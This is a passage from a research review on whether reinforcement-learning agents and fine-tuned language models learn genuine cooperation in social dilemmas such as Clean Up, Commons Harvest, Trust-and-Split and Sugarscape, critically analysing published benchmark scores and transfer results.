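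Agents without memory probably could not have represented perfect alternation, although Papadopoulos and colleagues write that agents in both versions could. Every episode starts from the same positions, so agents with fixed tables that always take the best listed action will play every episode the same way, and the same agent will keep winning. Agents with memory could have represented a simple rule that works for any number of agents, but they did not find it: agent 2 goes after agent 1 has won, agent 3 goes after agent 2 has won, and so on.

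If researchers measured only reward fairness in training, found a score of 0.96, and then saw one agent take every prize in a new environment, they might conclude that the agents' turn-taking had failed to transfer, even though the agents had never learned to take turns.

### What learning to take turns requires

An agent that gives up a prize gets nothing for it until its own turn comes, which may be many episodes later. Papadopoulos and colleagues think their agents failed partly because of this delay and partly because all the agents were changing their behaviour at once. Earlier two-player work shows how sensitive turn-taking is to such details.

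In *How Individuals Learn to Take Turns*, Helbing, Schönhof and colleagues (2005) had pairs of people choose repeatedly between a freeway and a side road. If both took the freeway, each got 0 points. If they split up, the one on the freeway got 300 and the other lost 100. Taking the freeway is always better in a single round, but two players who take turns on it average 100 points each per round. In 17 of 24 pairs, the players learned to alternate reliably. Agents in a simple learning model, which changed their response when their recent results were disappointing, also learned to alternate. The model included no altruism, but the agents never discovered alternation without occasional random changes.

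Turn-taking was harder for Q-learners. *Loss Aversion Fosters Coordination Among Independent Reinforcement Learners* (Gasparrini and Sánchez-Fibla, 2020) used a game with a large and a small reward, in which two agents get nothing if they choose the same one. When each agent made a single decision per episode, they could always learn to take turns, but only with a discount factor above 0.995, a learning rate below 0.5 and more than 100,000 episodes, whereas people had needed about 25 rounds. In a version where agents could change direction on the way, turn-taking disappeared at a discount factor of 0.99, and some agents put off the decision by switching back and forth indefinitely.

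Patience also matters in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In *Symmetric equilibrium of multi-agent reinforcement learning in repeated prisoner's dilemma* (2021), a Q-learner with a discount factor of 0.9 learned "win-stay, lose-shift", repeating a move that went well and changing one that did not. With a discount factor of 0.2, it learned to always defect.

Gasparrini and Sánchez-Fibla made turn-taking appear sooner by reducing an agent's reward whenever it had recently earned less than its partner. They measured success by dividing the smaller number of wins by the larger. Two agents that each won one equally long streak would get a perfect score, so a high score is weaker evidence of turn-taking than it appears.

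These results also suggest that longer training might have helped in the two-agent case of the Honey-Jar Game. Papadopoulos and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.999 and a learning rate of 0.3, which fit the conditions that worked in the earlier study, but they trained pairs for only 1,000 episodes, less than a hundredth of what the earlier agents needed. The comparison is rough because the games differ. Lack of training is a less likely explanation for the result in groups of ten, which had about 385,000 episodes. Papadopoulos and colleagues tried only one learning rate and one exploration schedule, and they present the result as a documented failure, not as a limit on what Q-learning can do.

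People also carried turn-taking over to a new game. When Helbing and colleagues put two pairs that had learned to alternate into a four-person version, the four quickly established a rotation, while groups of newcomers rarely did so within 300 rounds. The experienced players seem to have learned the idea of taking turns and only had to work out the order. A table-based learner could not have carried over its turn-taking, because a table for two players has no entries for four-player situations.

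### From tables to networks

That limitation is also the main objection to applying these studies to large neural networks. A table stores each situation separately, so what an agent learns in one situation doesn't carry over to similar ones. A network can generalize between them, and might learn something closer to the idea of taking turns. Weis and colleagues' agents, which could use the history of a game, did learn to cooperate from their own payoffs alone. Zhang and Zhao name their tables and fixed roles as limitations.

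Papadopoulos and colleagues tried a neural network in the three-agent game. It scored 0.126 on CALT, slightly below the 0.134 of the table-based agents and far below the 0.359 of random play. But they tested it only in the version without memory, where agents with fixed policies probably cannot alternate, no matter what they have learned. The result is therefore weak evidence about how a network with memory would do.

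The problems with the scores do not depend on the kind of learner. With either tables or networks, reward fairness does not account for order, and the total payoff on the ring does not show which way the agents are moving. The mirror edit could also work on a network, since it only reverses the observation and the action. However, the environment must be symmetric, and the researcher must already suspect that the agents prefer one side.

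## Cooperation with strangers in Clean Up and other Melting Pot games

Melting Pot is a collection of multi-agent games DeepMind built to test how well trained agents get on with strangers. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) introduced 21 games with about 85 test scenarios. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) expanded the collection to more than 50 games and 250 scenarios. Unlike the producers on the ring, whose role was fixed, agents in these games have to learn whether to contribute.

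For each game, the experimenters train one agent per player, and the agents learn together. In a test scenario, some of these agents play alongside bots that the designers trained separately to behave in a certain way, such as never contributing. The map and the rules stay the same and nobody learns during the test, so the test measures zero-shot transfer to new partners but not to new maps. The score is the average reward of the agents under test, excluding the bots.

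Leibo and colleagues used three learning algorithms, A3C, V-MPO and OPRE, and trained each agent for a billion steps. Selfish agents learned from their own reward, while prosocial agents learned from the average reward of all players, which corresponds to w = 1.

### The river and the orchard

Clean Up has seven players, who earn a point for each apple they pick. Pollution builds up in a nearby river at a constant rate. Apples grow more slowly as the river gets dirtier, and stop growing once pollution passes a certain level. A player can clean only the water just in front of it, so it has to leave the orchard to clean, and it earns no points for cleaning. Each player would therefore rather pick apples while others clean. Players can also fire a beam that removes another player for 50 steps.

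In Commons Harvest, sixteen players pick apples that grow back only if other apples remain nearby. When there are at least three apples within two cells of an empty spot, an apple has a 0.025 chance of regrowing there at each step, so the average wait is 40 steps. With two apples the average wait is 200 steps, and with one it is 1,000 steps, the length of an episode. A patch picked bare stays bare for the rest of the episode.

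In the open version of Commons Harvest, anyone can reach any patch, so all players must limit how much they harvest. In the closed version, the apples are in rooms, and one player can guard a room by firing at anyone who comes down the corridor.

### A guarded room in place of restraint

A simple calculation shows why the walls matter. Suppose three apples left on a patch produce a new one every ten steps on average. With the discount factor of 0.99 that these agents used, that supply is worth about 10 apples to an agent that has the patch to itself, so leaving the three apples is better than eating them. But if the chance that another agent will strip the patch is more than about 2.3 per cent per step, the supply is worth less than 3 apples, and a selfish agent should eat everything now. An agent with w = 1 doesn't have this reason to hurry, because an apple that another agent eats counts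 as much as one it eats itself.

The V-MPO agents' scores fit this reasoning. In the last two columns, bots that fire often and over-pick fill some of the sixteen places.

| Agents | Closed | Open | Open, with 2 bots | Open, with 6 bots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 99.4 | 16.3 | 16.2 | 15.9 |
| Prosocial | 26.1 | 65.7 | 24.5 | 13.4 |
| Random | 0.3 | 30.0 | 10.1 | 2.3 |

Leibo and colleagues trained separate agents for each version and did not move a policy from one map to the other. The selfish agents had the same learning rule and the same kind of reward in both versions, but they picked sustainably only in the closed one, where they could keep others out. In the open version, they ruined the orchard. Sustainable picking in the closed version is therefore no evidence that an agent would hold back in the open one.

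In the open version, agents that moved at random scored almost twice as much as the selfish ones, presumably because they picked too slowly to exhaust the patches. A moderate score can therefore result from inefficient picking as well as from restraint.

In the open version, the prosocial agents did well only when they played with each other. With two bots present, their score fell by more than half, and with six they did slightly worse than the selfish agents. The scores do not show whether the prosocial agents stopped holding back or kept holding back while the bots stripped the patches.

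A third version gives each room two entrances, so two players have to guard it together and share the apples. Leibo and colleagues wanted bots that would be good partners here, but knew that current agents had great difficulty learning this kind of trust, so they penalised the bots in training for crossing an invisible line down the middle of the room. The bots learned to treat the line as a wall. Each guarded one entrance and took apples only from its own side, as a trustworthy partner would. An observer could easily have mistaken this for trust, but it was a habit tied to that environment.

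### Clean Up with different partners

The table gives average scores in Clean Up. "Own group" means all seven agents that trained together. The altruists are four bots that clean and rarely eat, and the free-riders are three bots that eat and never clean. The turn-takers are four bots that alternate between cleaning and eating. In the last column, copies of a single agent fill all seven places.

| Agents | Own group | Altruists | Free-riders | Turn-takers, clean first | Turn-takers, eat first | Copies of one agent |
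|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish A3C | 0.0 | 91.5 | 0.0 | 39.2 | 28.8 | 0.0 |
| Selfish OPRE | 0.0 | 330.6 | 0.0 | 181.3 | 126.0 | 0.0 |
| Selfish V-MPO | 0.0 | 280.5 | 0.0 | 137.7 | 93.9 | 0.9 |
| Prosocial A3C | 36.9 | 380.3 | 3.5 | 156.8 | 113.6 | 20.9 |
| Prosocial OPRE | 72.8 | 290.7 | 18.7 | 122.5 | 90.1 | 16.7 |
| Prosocial V-MPO | 188.6 | 354.5 | 28.4 | 185.1 | 159.3 | 13.5 |

The selfish agents earned nothing when they played with one another because too few of them cleaned. Leibo and colleagues report that only the prosocial agents learned policies significantly better than random play. However, selfish OPRE agents scored 330.6 when they played with altruistic bots, since they could rely on the bots to clean. Free-riding is the right response in this scenario because further cleaning would add little.

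The scenario in which the turn-takers clean first shows how hard these scores are to interpret. Three trained agents join four bots, which clean for 250 steps, eat for 250 steps, and then repeat both phases. Ideally, the trained agents should eat while the bots clean and clean while the bots eat, so that someone is always cleaning the river. Leibo and colleagues point out that an agent that decides what to do based on the opening of the game will see the bots cleaning and wrongly conclude that it can eat throughout.

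Prosocial V-MPO agents scored 185.1 in this scenario and selfish OPRE agents scored 181.3. The selfish OPRE agents had earned nothing in their own group, so they probably did little or no cleaning here and ate the apples that the bots' two cleaning phases produced. The bots follow a fixed schedule whatever the other players do, so nothing discouraged this behavior. A good score in a scenario designed for turn-taking therefore does not show that an agent takes turns. Both scores were also less than half the 385.9 reached by an A3C agent that trained on this scenario for its own reward alone.

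The version in which the bots eat first is slightly more informative, because nobody cleans for the first 250 steps unless the trained agents do. Five of the six types of agent scored between 26 and 32 per cent less than when the bots cleaned first. Prosocial V-MPO agents scored only 14 per cent less, which is consistent with some of them cleaning at the start. This is weak evidence, and a count of cleaning actions in each phase would be much better.

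Other scenarios do penalise free-riding. In the 2021 version, some bots clean only while at least one other player is cleaning, and stricter ones require two. Agapiou and colleagues raised these thresholds to two and three. But even with such partners, an agent may clean only because doing so increases its own reward. The agents in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024) account for their partners' learning. In a two-player version of Clean Up, they cooperated with each other but exploited partners that lacked this ability, so their cooperation looks more like reciprocity than concern for others.

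### When everyone plays the same policy

The last column of the table shows scores from what Leibo and colleagues call the universalization test. They pick one trained agent at random and fill every place in the game with copies of it, to see what would happen if everyone behaved like that agent. Prosocial V-MPO agents scored 13.5 on this test, compared with 188.6 in their own group.

A fixed division of labour could cause such a drop. Suppose two of the seven agents always clean the river and the other five always eat apples. Together they do well. But with probability 5/7 the test picks an eater, so all seven players are eaters and no apples grow. Otherwise all seven are cleaners, and hardly anyone picks the apples.

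The same division of labour would be a problem in the free-rider scenario. The test there draws four agents independently from the trained group, so it would draw no cleaner about 26 per cent of the time, or (5/7)⁴. The fall to 28.4 may therefore be due partly to missing cleaners and partly to the bots eating what the others produced.

Leibo and colleagues illustrate this problem with a different game, in which players carry molecules to keep two food-producing reactions going. Selfish OPRE agents scored 237.9 in their own group and at least 138 in each scenario with unfamiliar bots, but only 1.5 when copies of one agent filled every place. The agents had specialised, and each needed the others to do their part. In the open version of Commons Harvest, by contrast, prosocial V-MPO agents scored 65.9 when copies of one agent filled every place and 65.7 in their own group. Holding back from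 harvesting does not require different roles, so copies of any one agent could fill every place.

If a prosocial agent in Clean Up really is a specialised eater, it may never have learned to clean, which is a capability failure, or it may be able to clean but wait in the orchard anyway, which is goal misgeneralization. By the standard of Shah and colleagues, briefly training the agent to clean would help to distinguish the two.

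### Why prosocial agents scored lower overall

Averaged over all the games, prosocial agents did worse than selfish ones, partly because the score doesn't include the bots' rewards. In one scenario, a single agent plays a Prisoner's Dilemma, with the same payoffs as the earlier example, among seven bots that always cooperate. Exploiting the bots gives the best score, and selfish A3C agents earned 30.9 while prosocial ones earned 5.7. But an agent with w = 1 should cooperate, since its w is well above this game's threshold of 1/3.

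However, unwillingness to exploit others cannot fully explain why the prosocial A3C agents earned only 5.7 among cooperative strangers, since they earned far more in their own group, 20.0 each.

Prosocial agents also had little practice with uncooperative partners. In a Stag Hunt, prosocial OPRE agents earned 41.6 in their own group but only 2.4 among bots that always hunted hare, although hare is worth the same whatever the partner does. Selfish OPRE agents earned 29.5 in their own group and 26.4 among the bots. Leibo and colleagues explain that the prosocial agents had learned only cooperative strategies, which left them open to exploitation. An agent that cares about others would still do better by switching to hare when nobody else hunts stag, so the failure looks like a habit or a gap in skill rather than too much concern for others.

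In *RPM*, Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2022) trained agents with more varied partners so that they would perform better with unfamiliar ones. They saved earlier versions of the agents, sorted by how much reward they had earned, and sometimes had a random selection of these versions play an episode. This improved scores with unfamiliar partners in several Melting Pot games, by up to 402 per cent.

The bots' rewards are more useful than the agents' own for judging whether the agents are concerned for others. Leibo and colleagues found that, on average, bots earned more when they played with prosocial agents than with selfish ones. This is probably the best evidence from Melting Pot that training on group reward can benefit strangers. But an agent that picks fewer apples or fires less often will leave more for others whether or not it is concerned for them.

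Agapiou and colleagues found the same overall pattern in the larger collection a year later. Prosocial agents were again the only ones to do significantly better than random in Clean Up. They also give two examples of misleading scores. In a coin-collecting game, none of the agents learned to cooperate, but all appeared to do well because scores were scaled relative to the random agent's, which was terrible. In one cooking scenario, the random agent beat every trained agent because it stayed out of the way of the competent bots.

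### The 2023 contest

*Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) describes a public contest in which more than 600 people took part in 2023. Its four games were Clean Up, a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game about planting berries and a game about claiming territory. The organisers tested agents from 23 teams on 51 scenarios the teams had not seen, and eight teams beat the best earlier agents.

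The winning entry used a separate set of hand-written rules for each game instead of learning. It included a pathfinding algorithm, a way to distinguish teammates from strangers, and rules for avoiding enemy fire. Its developers could watch the rules fail and correct them, which was practical because the games are fairly easy to understand. Other successful teams adjusted the rewards in training, trained agents on the sum of their rewards, or combined learning with imitation.

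Strangers often did badly when they played with high-scoring teams, especially when those teams used hand-written rules. In one video of the territory game, two teammates eliminate the only stranger and then share the land peacefully. The organisers had defined cooperative intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals in ways that also promote social welfare, but ranked the teams only by their own agents' rewards. They concluded that several measures of welfare would have been better.

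The top two teams also did very well in some of the games and very badly in others. Each team could submit different agents for each game, so the contest did not test whether cooperation learned in one game would carry over to another.

### Social preferences in the reward

Instead of sharing all rewards equally, designers can reward agents for dividing them in particular ways. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (2018) penalised agents for earning more or less than others. In a version of Harvest, the penalty for earning less helped much more than the penalty for earning more, and it worked even when only one of the five agents had it. An agent penalised for earning less has a reason to fire at those who take too much, so the other four may have held back to avoid punishment. If so, they would probably over-pick again without the punisher.

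Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, combined altruism and fairness in one formula. For two agents it is

u = (αxᵖ + (1 − α)yᵖ)^(1/p)

where x is the agent's own future reward, y is the other's, and α is the weight on its own. With p = 1 this is an ordinary weighted sum, and as p falls, the smaller of the two rewards counts for more. With α = 0.5 and p = −1, for example, rewards of 9 and 1 are worth 1.8, while rewards of 4 and 4 are worth 4. The agent prefers the equal split although the total is lower. In Clean Up and Harvest, groups with such preferences earned more, and divided it more equally, than selfish or inequity-averse agents. The altruistic part mainly encouraged agents to contribute, and the fairness part encouraged them to do so mutually.

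Computing the rewards in these studies requires knowing what the other agents earn, which is rarely possible outside a simulation. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) let each agent estimate the others' rewards instead. An agent learns to predict its own reward from what it sees and does, then uses the same predictor on what it sees others do. Mohamed and colleagues compared these agents with others that received the true rewards.

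In Clean Up with five agents, each agent in the most productive group had access to the true rewards and was rewarded when the others did well. The group collected about 1,530 apples per episode, but the two poorest agents did 96 per cent of the cleaning, and the poorest earned nothing. Rewarding agents for everyone's income had split the group into eaters and cleaners, a kind of specialisation that the universalization test penalises.

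A group whose agents disliked inequality and estimated each other's rewards collected about 12 per cent fewer apples. Each agent did about a fifth of the cleaning and ate about a fifth of the apples. Copies of one such agent might do better on the universalization test, since every agent has learned both jobs, but the main experiments include no strangers or new maps.

Dislike of inequality can also backfire. When agents knew the true rewards and had a strong penalty for being ahead, they stopped eating apples. In this version of Commons Harvest, a hit from the beam takes 50 points from its target. Agents there that disliked inequality and knew the true rewards almost stopped harvesting or fired at one another, and ended with a total of −1,935. Neither result looks much like concern for others, even though the agents' rewards included the others' payoffs.

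Mohamed and colleagues also ran a test similar to the one in which a prize is worth more to the partner. They made apples worth 2 points to two of the five agents in Clean Up and 1 point to the rest. An agent that wanted to maximize the group's total would have reason to leave apples for those two. But the two ate about as many apples as the others, even in groups that trained with the true rewards. This is only weak evidence that the agents lack concern for others, because an agent that leaves an apple cannot control who picks it.

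Another approach is to mix agents with different preferences in one population. The 2020 study that gave each agent a target for dividing rewards also tried this. McKee, Leibo and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, count it among the studies that obtained more general policies by varying the agents in training. In their own experiments, giving agents such preferences made a population more varied, but training with varied partners improved performance in only some games.

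### Moving a trained policy elsewhere

McKee and colleagues also tested agents on new maps. One of their four games was HarvestPatch, a six-player game similar to Commons Harvest. They trained agents on 1, 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 maps and tested them on 100 others. Agents trained on more maps earned more reward on the new ones, which shows that performance transferred. But they could have earned more by finding apples faster or by leaving more to regrow, so their reward alone doesn't show whether restraint also transferred.

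A limited search found no study that trains an agent with reinforcement learning in one of these social dilemmas and tests it in another without further training. *You Only Align Once* reports such a transfer for a language model. Melting Pot is not set up for this kind of test because agents' observations and available actions may differ between its games.

*OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer by varying both the maps and the rules, although it tests general-purpose language models rather than policies trained in one game and moved to another. Its versions of Clean Up and Commons Harvest each have tens of millions of possible rule sets. In Clean Up, for example, players have to discover which pairs of tools remove which kinds of waste. Each team of five copies of a model played five rounds on the same map with the same hidden rules, and each player could keep notes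 between rounds.

Learning the rules often raised the score, but it did not reliably sustain cooperation. In Clean Up, fewer and fewer players cleaned, and in Commons Harvest all eight models eventually exhausted the apples. When Guo and colleagues put different models in the same game, one cooperative player kept the river clean at the expense of its own reward, but no single player could keep the orchard from running out. The orchard lasts only if almost everyone holds back, while the river needs only some of the players to clean it, so a failed harvest is weak evidence about any individual player.

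Commons Harvest would be a good place to start with trained policies because its open and closed versions have the same rules and differ mainly in their walls. An experimenter could train agents in the closed version, place them in the open one, and count how often they take the last apple of a patch when alone and when others are near. A competent selfish agent should leave the apple when it is alone, at least until the episode is nearly over, and take it when others are likely to take it. An agent with w = 1 should leave it in both cases. If an agent takes the last apple even when alone with plenty of time left, its habits may have depended on the walls, or it may never have learned how apples regrow.

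## Language models trained to cooperate in one game

Language models make it easier to move a trained policy from one social dilemma to another. They receive a game as text and answer in text, so a model trained on one game can at least attempt any other that fits in a prompt. Unlike the agents in Melting Pot, a language model has also been trained on a great deal of text about fairness and keeping promises before developers fine-tune it (train it further on a narrower task).

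### Greedy agents and generous ones

Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, tested whether this background keeps models from learning to defect. They trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families in three two-player games. Each agent played against a copy of itself and learned only from its own payoff. All the models learned greedy strategies in all three games. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, with the actions renamed A and B to disguise the game, the models showed some cooperation at first but lost it during training.

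The most elaborate game, Trust-and-Split, lasts ten rounds. In each round two players divide ten coins, and each holds a private card showing rock, paper or scissors. A coin is worth 10 points to the player with the winning card and 1 point to the other. The players send each other one message, then both ask for a number of coins at the same time. If they ask for more than ten in total, each gets a share in proportion to its request. Both cards and both requests become public before the next round.

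The pair earns most when the player with the losing card asks for nothing. The other player then gets 100 points, so each averages 50 over many rounds. If both ask for everything, they get five coins each, worth 50 points to one and 5 to the other, for an average of 27.5. Agents given standard training ended at exactly that average. They told each other the truth about their cards and then asked for all the coins.

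Piche and colleagues also trained agents on the sum of both players' rewards (w = 1). These agents earned 49.9 with each other but only 17.5 against greedy agents, which earned 50.6.

This is mostly how an agent should act to maximize the summed reward. Against a partner that always asks for ten coins, an agent with w = 1 should still ask for everything when it has the winning card and for nothing when it has the losing one. It would average 25 points and its partner 52.5, a total of 77.5, whereas always asking for everything would lower the total to 55. The trained cooperators' actual total was 68.1, so they did fall short of their own goal. They had practised only with partners as generous as themselves, so they may never have learned to insist on their share when their card was better.

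### Advantage Alignment

Piche and colleagues wanted agents that cooperate but are harder to exploit, so they adapted Advantage Alignment, a method some of them had helped develop for small networks. It builds on a quantity called the advantage. To calculate it, the program runs several games with the same random events, such as the same cards, and compares what an agent earned from a given round onwards with the average for the other games. If the difference is positive, training makes the agent's action in that round more likely.

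Let A₁(t) be the agent's advantage in round t and A₂(t) its partner's. Standard training adjusts the agent's action in proportion to A₁(t). Advantage Alignment uses

A₁(t) + βγ × A₂(t) × P(t)

where P(t) = γA₁(t − 1) + γ²A₁(t − 2) + …

P(t) measures how well the agent has done in earlier rounds, with recent rounds counting most. The discount factor is γ, and β sets the strength of the added term.

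Suppose β = 1 and γ = 0.9, and the agent leaves some coins for its partner, so that A₁(t) = −1 and A₂(t) = 3. If things have gone well for the agent and P(t) = 1, the sum is −1 + 2.7 = 1.7, and training makes the generous action more likely. If things have gone badly and P(t) = −1, the sum is −1 − 2.7 = −3.7, and training makes the same action less likely.

The factor βγP(t) therefore works like the weight w, except that it changes during a game. It is positive after good rounds and negative after bad ones, and when it is negative, training favours actions that hurt the partner. The agent in this derivation is entirely self-interested. The derivation assumes that the partner chooses an action more often the more that action is worth to the partner. An agent that rewards its partner for good rounds and punishes it for bad ones therefore gives the partner a reason to behave in ways that suit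 the agent.

The method needs the partner's rewards only during training. Afterwards, the agent sees only its own observations. When Piche and colleagues set β to zero, every run again produced greedy agents.

### What the partners earned

The table gives average points per round for Qwen models with 7 billion parameters. In Split No-Comm, the players divide hats, books and balls without sending messages, and each knows what the items are worth to the other. The cooperator in that game is a script that takes the items worth more to it, leaves those worth more to its partner and splits the rest. In Trust-and-Split, the cooperators are the agents trained on summed rewards.

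| First player and second player | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|
| Advantage Alignment and itself | 109.8 each | 41.6 each |
| Advantage Alignment and cooperator | 134.0 and 102.7 | 44.9 and 37.1 |
| Advantage Alignment and greedy agent | 82.0 and 86.5 | 26.2 and 30.0 |
| Cooperator and greedy agent | 68.3 and 141.7 | 17.5 and 50.6 |
| Greedy agent and itself | 82.5 each | 27.5 each |

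The agents cooperated fairly well with each other and lost little to greedy agents, which already counts against the idea that they had a fixed concern for their partner. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, with payoffs R = 3, S = 0, T = 5 and P = 1, they cooperated with a script that always cooperates and, after the first round, defected against one that always defects. If each round is considered separately, the first choice requires the weight w on the partner's payoff to be at least 2/3, and the second requires it to be at most 1/4. No single w can explain both choices, but tit-for-tat can.

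The result with cooperators in Split No-Comm suggests that the agents' reciprocity was self-interested. An agent that simply returned its partner's generosity would have left the cooperator with as many points as it took for itself. These agents took 134.0 points and left 102.7. Full cooperation would have given each player about 128, so the agents gained about 6 points while their partners lost about 25. An agent that recognized this trade and had w above roughly 1/4 would have rejected it.

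Some of that gap comes from failed training, because two of the eight runs in this game ended in persistent greed and the averages include them. If those two played exactly like the scripted greedy agent, the other six would have averaged about 131 points and left the cooperator with about 114. The agent's advantage in those six runs is smaller, but the cooperator still lost nearly four points for each point the agent gained. In Trust-and-Split, the difference between 44.9 and 37.1 is within the spread between runs, so it adds little evidence.

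More direct evidence of reciprocity comes from agents trained only to maximize their own payoff against a frozen opponent. They learned to cooperate when the opponent was an Advantage Alignment agent, because greedy play no longer earned them more. Agents trained the same way against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger open model from OpenAI, learned to exploit it, in some games by falsely insisting that scissors beat rock.

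These results don't show whether the reciprocity would carry over to another game, because Piche and colleagues tested each policy only in the game where it had trained. Their test of "transfer" repeated the training with a different model, Olmo 3, and all three runs broke down and produced malformed text. Testing the existing policies in another game would be easy. Each one is a small set of extra weights on the same base model, so the version trained on the Prisoner's Dilemma could play Trust-and-Split without modification.

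To separate concern from reciprocity, the experimenters would also have to remove the prospect of future rounds, much as Test 2 of the prize game removes the spoiling. They could tell the agent that it will play one round with a partner it will never meet again, and that the coins are worth 1 to it and 10 to the partner. An agent that left the coins might be concerned for its partner, or it might be following the rule "ask for nothing when the other number is bigger", which earned the maximum score in games where every value was 1 or 10. Testing values such as 5 and 6, or 3 and 9, would show the ratio at which the agent switches between taking and leaving the coins, if it does.

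### From a voting game to a trading world

*You Only Align Once* provides the best evidence that a language model can carry cooperation from one game into another. The study trained Qwen3-14B on the Red-Black Game, a team version of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two teams of five play ten rounds. In each round, the members of each team argue and then vote for black (cooperate) or red (defect). Each team gets 3 points if both choose black and loses 3 if both choose red. If they differ, the team that chose red gains 6 and the other loses 6. In three of the rounds, points are multiplied by three, five and ten, respectively.

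The model learned by imitation, without a reward. A larger model, Kimi-K2, wrote speeches and votes for 10,000 simulated games against scripted opponents, some of which defected in every round. Kimi-K2 was instructed to make arguments about everyone's welfare and to vote for cooperation every time, even after the other team had exploited it. A filter then removed examples containing reasoning about retaliation, a behaviour that Advantage Alignment encourages.

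With these payoffs, an agent with w of at least 1/3 should vote black whatever the other team does. The training examples are therefore fully consistent with both an agent that has concern for others and one that always votes for the cooperative option and has learned to talk well about the common good. In several prompts, the stated goal is the highest total across both teams, which makes the votes even less informative. In a scenario about trade policy, for instance, the advisers' task is to maximise the combined welfare of both nations, so a model that votes to cooperate may simply be following instructions.

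One fine-tuned agent among four unmodified teammates raised the team's cooperation rate from 24.8 to 62.2 per cent in scenarios it had not trained on. A team of five fine-tuned agents cooperated 95.6 per cent of the time. When the experimenters let the single agent announce its vote but not argue for it, the rate fell to 38 per cent, evidently because much of what the model had learned was how to persuade.

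The experimenters then moved the model, without further training, to Sugarscape, a simulation where 100 agents live on a grid, consume sugar and spice, and die if they run out of either. Half of them need more sugar and half need more spice, so neighbours have good reason to trade. They chat, make offers, and then decide whether to deliver what they promised. The experimenters ran one population of fine-tuned agents and one of unmodified agents, and gave every agent the same "exploiter" prompt, which describes trust as a liability and sets the goal of accumulating as much as possible.

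| | Fine-tuned | Unmodified |
|---|---|---|
| Encounters that ended in a trade | 91.5% | 21.6% |
| Agents that died of old age, not starvation | 85% | 13% |
| Average lifespan in time steps | 72.4 | 44.3 |
| Average wealth at death | 144.6 | 47.5 |

### A cooperative disposition, or a readiness to agree

The difference is very large, and the two games have little in common on the surface. The figures support the conclusion that fine-tuning made the agents much more willing to complete trades. *You Only Align Once* goes beyond this evidence when it concludes that fine-tuning instils "a disposition that actively reshapes beliefs through interaction".

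Completing trades was also in each agent's own interest. An agent with 45 units of sugar and hardly any spice will die unless another agent sells it spice. The fine-tuned agents became three times as rich as the others, so they achieved the selfish goal in their prompt far better. A competent agent with w = 0 should have traded a great deal in this world, and the unmodified agents' behaviour made little sense for exploiters.

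The wording of the prompt may explain part of their failure. It tells agents to trade when this increases their total holdings, and it defines success as the sum of sugar and spice. By that measure trade is zero-sum, because any swap that raises one agent's total lowers the other's by the same amount. An agent that took the rule literally would refuse every fair exchange. The fine-tuned agents may have traded more partly because they followed this instruction less closely. The wording cannot explain all of the failure, since unmodified agents with a neutral prompt completed only 34.8 per cent of their trades and three quarters of them starved.

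The evidence that the agents' beliefs changed is weak. Each agent had a score between −1 (pure self-interest) and 1 (pure altruism), starting at −0.8. It adjusted this score after encounters according to how fair they had seemed. The fine-tuned agents' scores rose by 0.046 on average, to about −0.75. A small rise would be expected anyway, because these agents completed more trades.

Since the experimenters fine-tuned the whole population, every agent also met only partners with the same training. Two agents that both tend to accept offers will trade often, even if the other's welfare has no effect on either one's decisions. Another experiment in the study partly addresses this objection by mixing fine-tuned agents with unmodified ones that had a neutral prompt. Between 76 and 83 per cent of encounters between the two groups ended in a trade, so the fine-tuned agents can trade with partners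 that lack their training. However, the fine-tuned agents in that experiment also had an altruist prompt telling them to accept bad deals to save a starving partner, so the result does not separate the effect of the training from that of the prompt.

The fine-tuned agents also did little to improve trade among the others. Trades between two unmodified agents succeeded 34.5 per cent of the time when a fifth of the population was fine-tuned and 30.2 per cent when two fifths were, about the same as or less than with no fine-tuned agents. The rate reached 38.2 per cent when half were fine-tuned.

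Fine-tuning on general reasoning problems did not produce the effect in the Red-Black Game, where a team of five such models cooperated only 31 per cent of the time, so the content of the training examples clearly mattered there. But the experimenters did not report this control in Sugarscape, where practice at discussing a decision and then committing to it might have helped by itself. An even better control would be an existing model trained by the same procedure on speeches in favour of defection. When placed among unmodified Llama models, it cut their cooperation from 62 to 13 per cent. If it also traded well in Sugarscape, cooperative training could not be the reason for its success.

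Another check used a different kind of game, in which players choose how much to contribute to a common pool. As the number of fine-tuned agents rose from none to four, the unmodified agents' average contribution rose from 58.5 to 73.4. This again shows that the fine-tuned model can influence others, but still leaves largely open what the model would give up itself.

Sugarscape could still provide a good test of concern, because agents sometimes make mistakes. Suppose a partner with only eight units of spice, enough for four days, offers six of them for a little sugar. A selfish agent would accept, and so would one that had merely learned to be agreeable. An agent with concern for its partner would refuse or propose better terms, provided it could see that the partner was about to starve. To tell selfishness from agreeableness, the experimenters could have the partner demand equally ruinous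 terms from the agent, which only an agreeable agent should accept. One fine-tuned agent among 99 unmodified ones, all with the same prompt, would be enough for both tests.

### Moral rewards in the Prisoner's Dilemma

In the earlier paper *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) put the moral goal directly into the reward. They fine-tuned a small language model on the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with rewards based on ethical theories. A utilitarian reward added up both players' payoffs. A deontological reward, based on duty rather than results, penalised the agent for defecting against a partner that had just cooperated. They name goal misgeneralization as a problem they want to address, and they tested the trained models in four other two-player, two-action games.

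Some of the moral behaviour carried over, but the model trained on the utilitarian reward kept choosing "cooperate" even where the players would have earned the highest joint payoff by choosing "defect".

This could happen because of the payoffs in the training game, which are R = 3, S = 0, T = 4 and P = 1. The joint payoff is 6 if both players cooperate, 4 if one does and 2 if neither does, so cooperating adds 2 to the total whatever the partner does. A model that uses the payoffs to maximise the total will therefore always cooperate, and so will a model that ignores the payoffs and always picks the cooperative action. The deontological reward does not distinguish between the two models either, because neither defects and so neither incurs the penalty.

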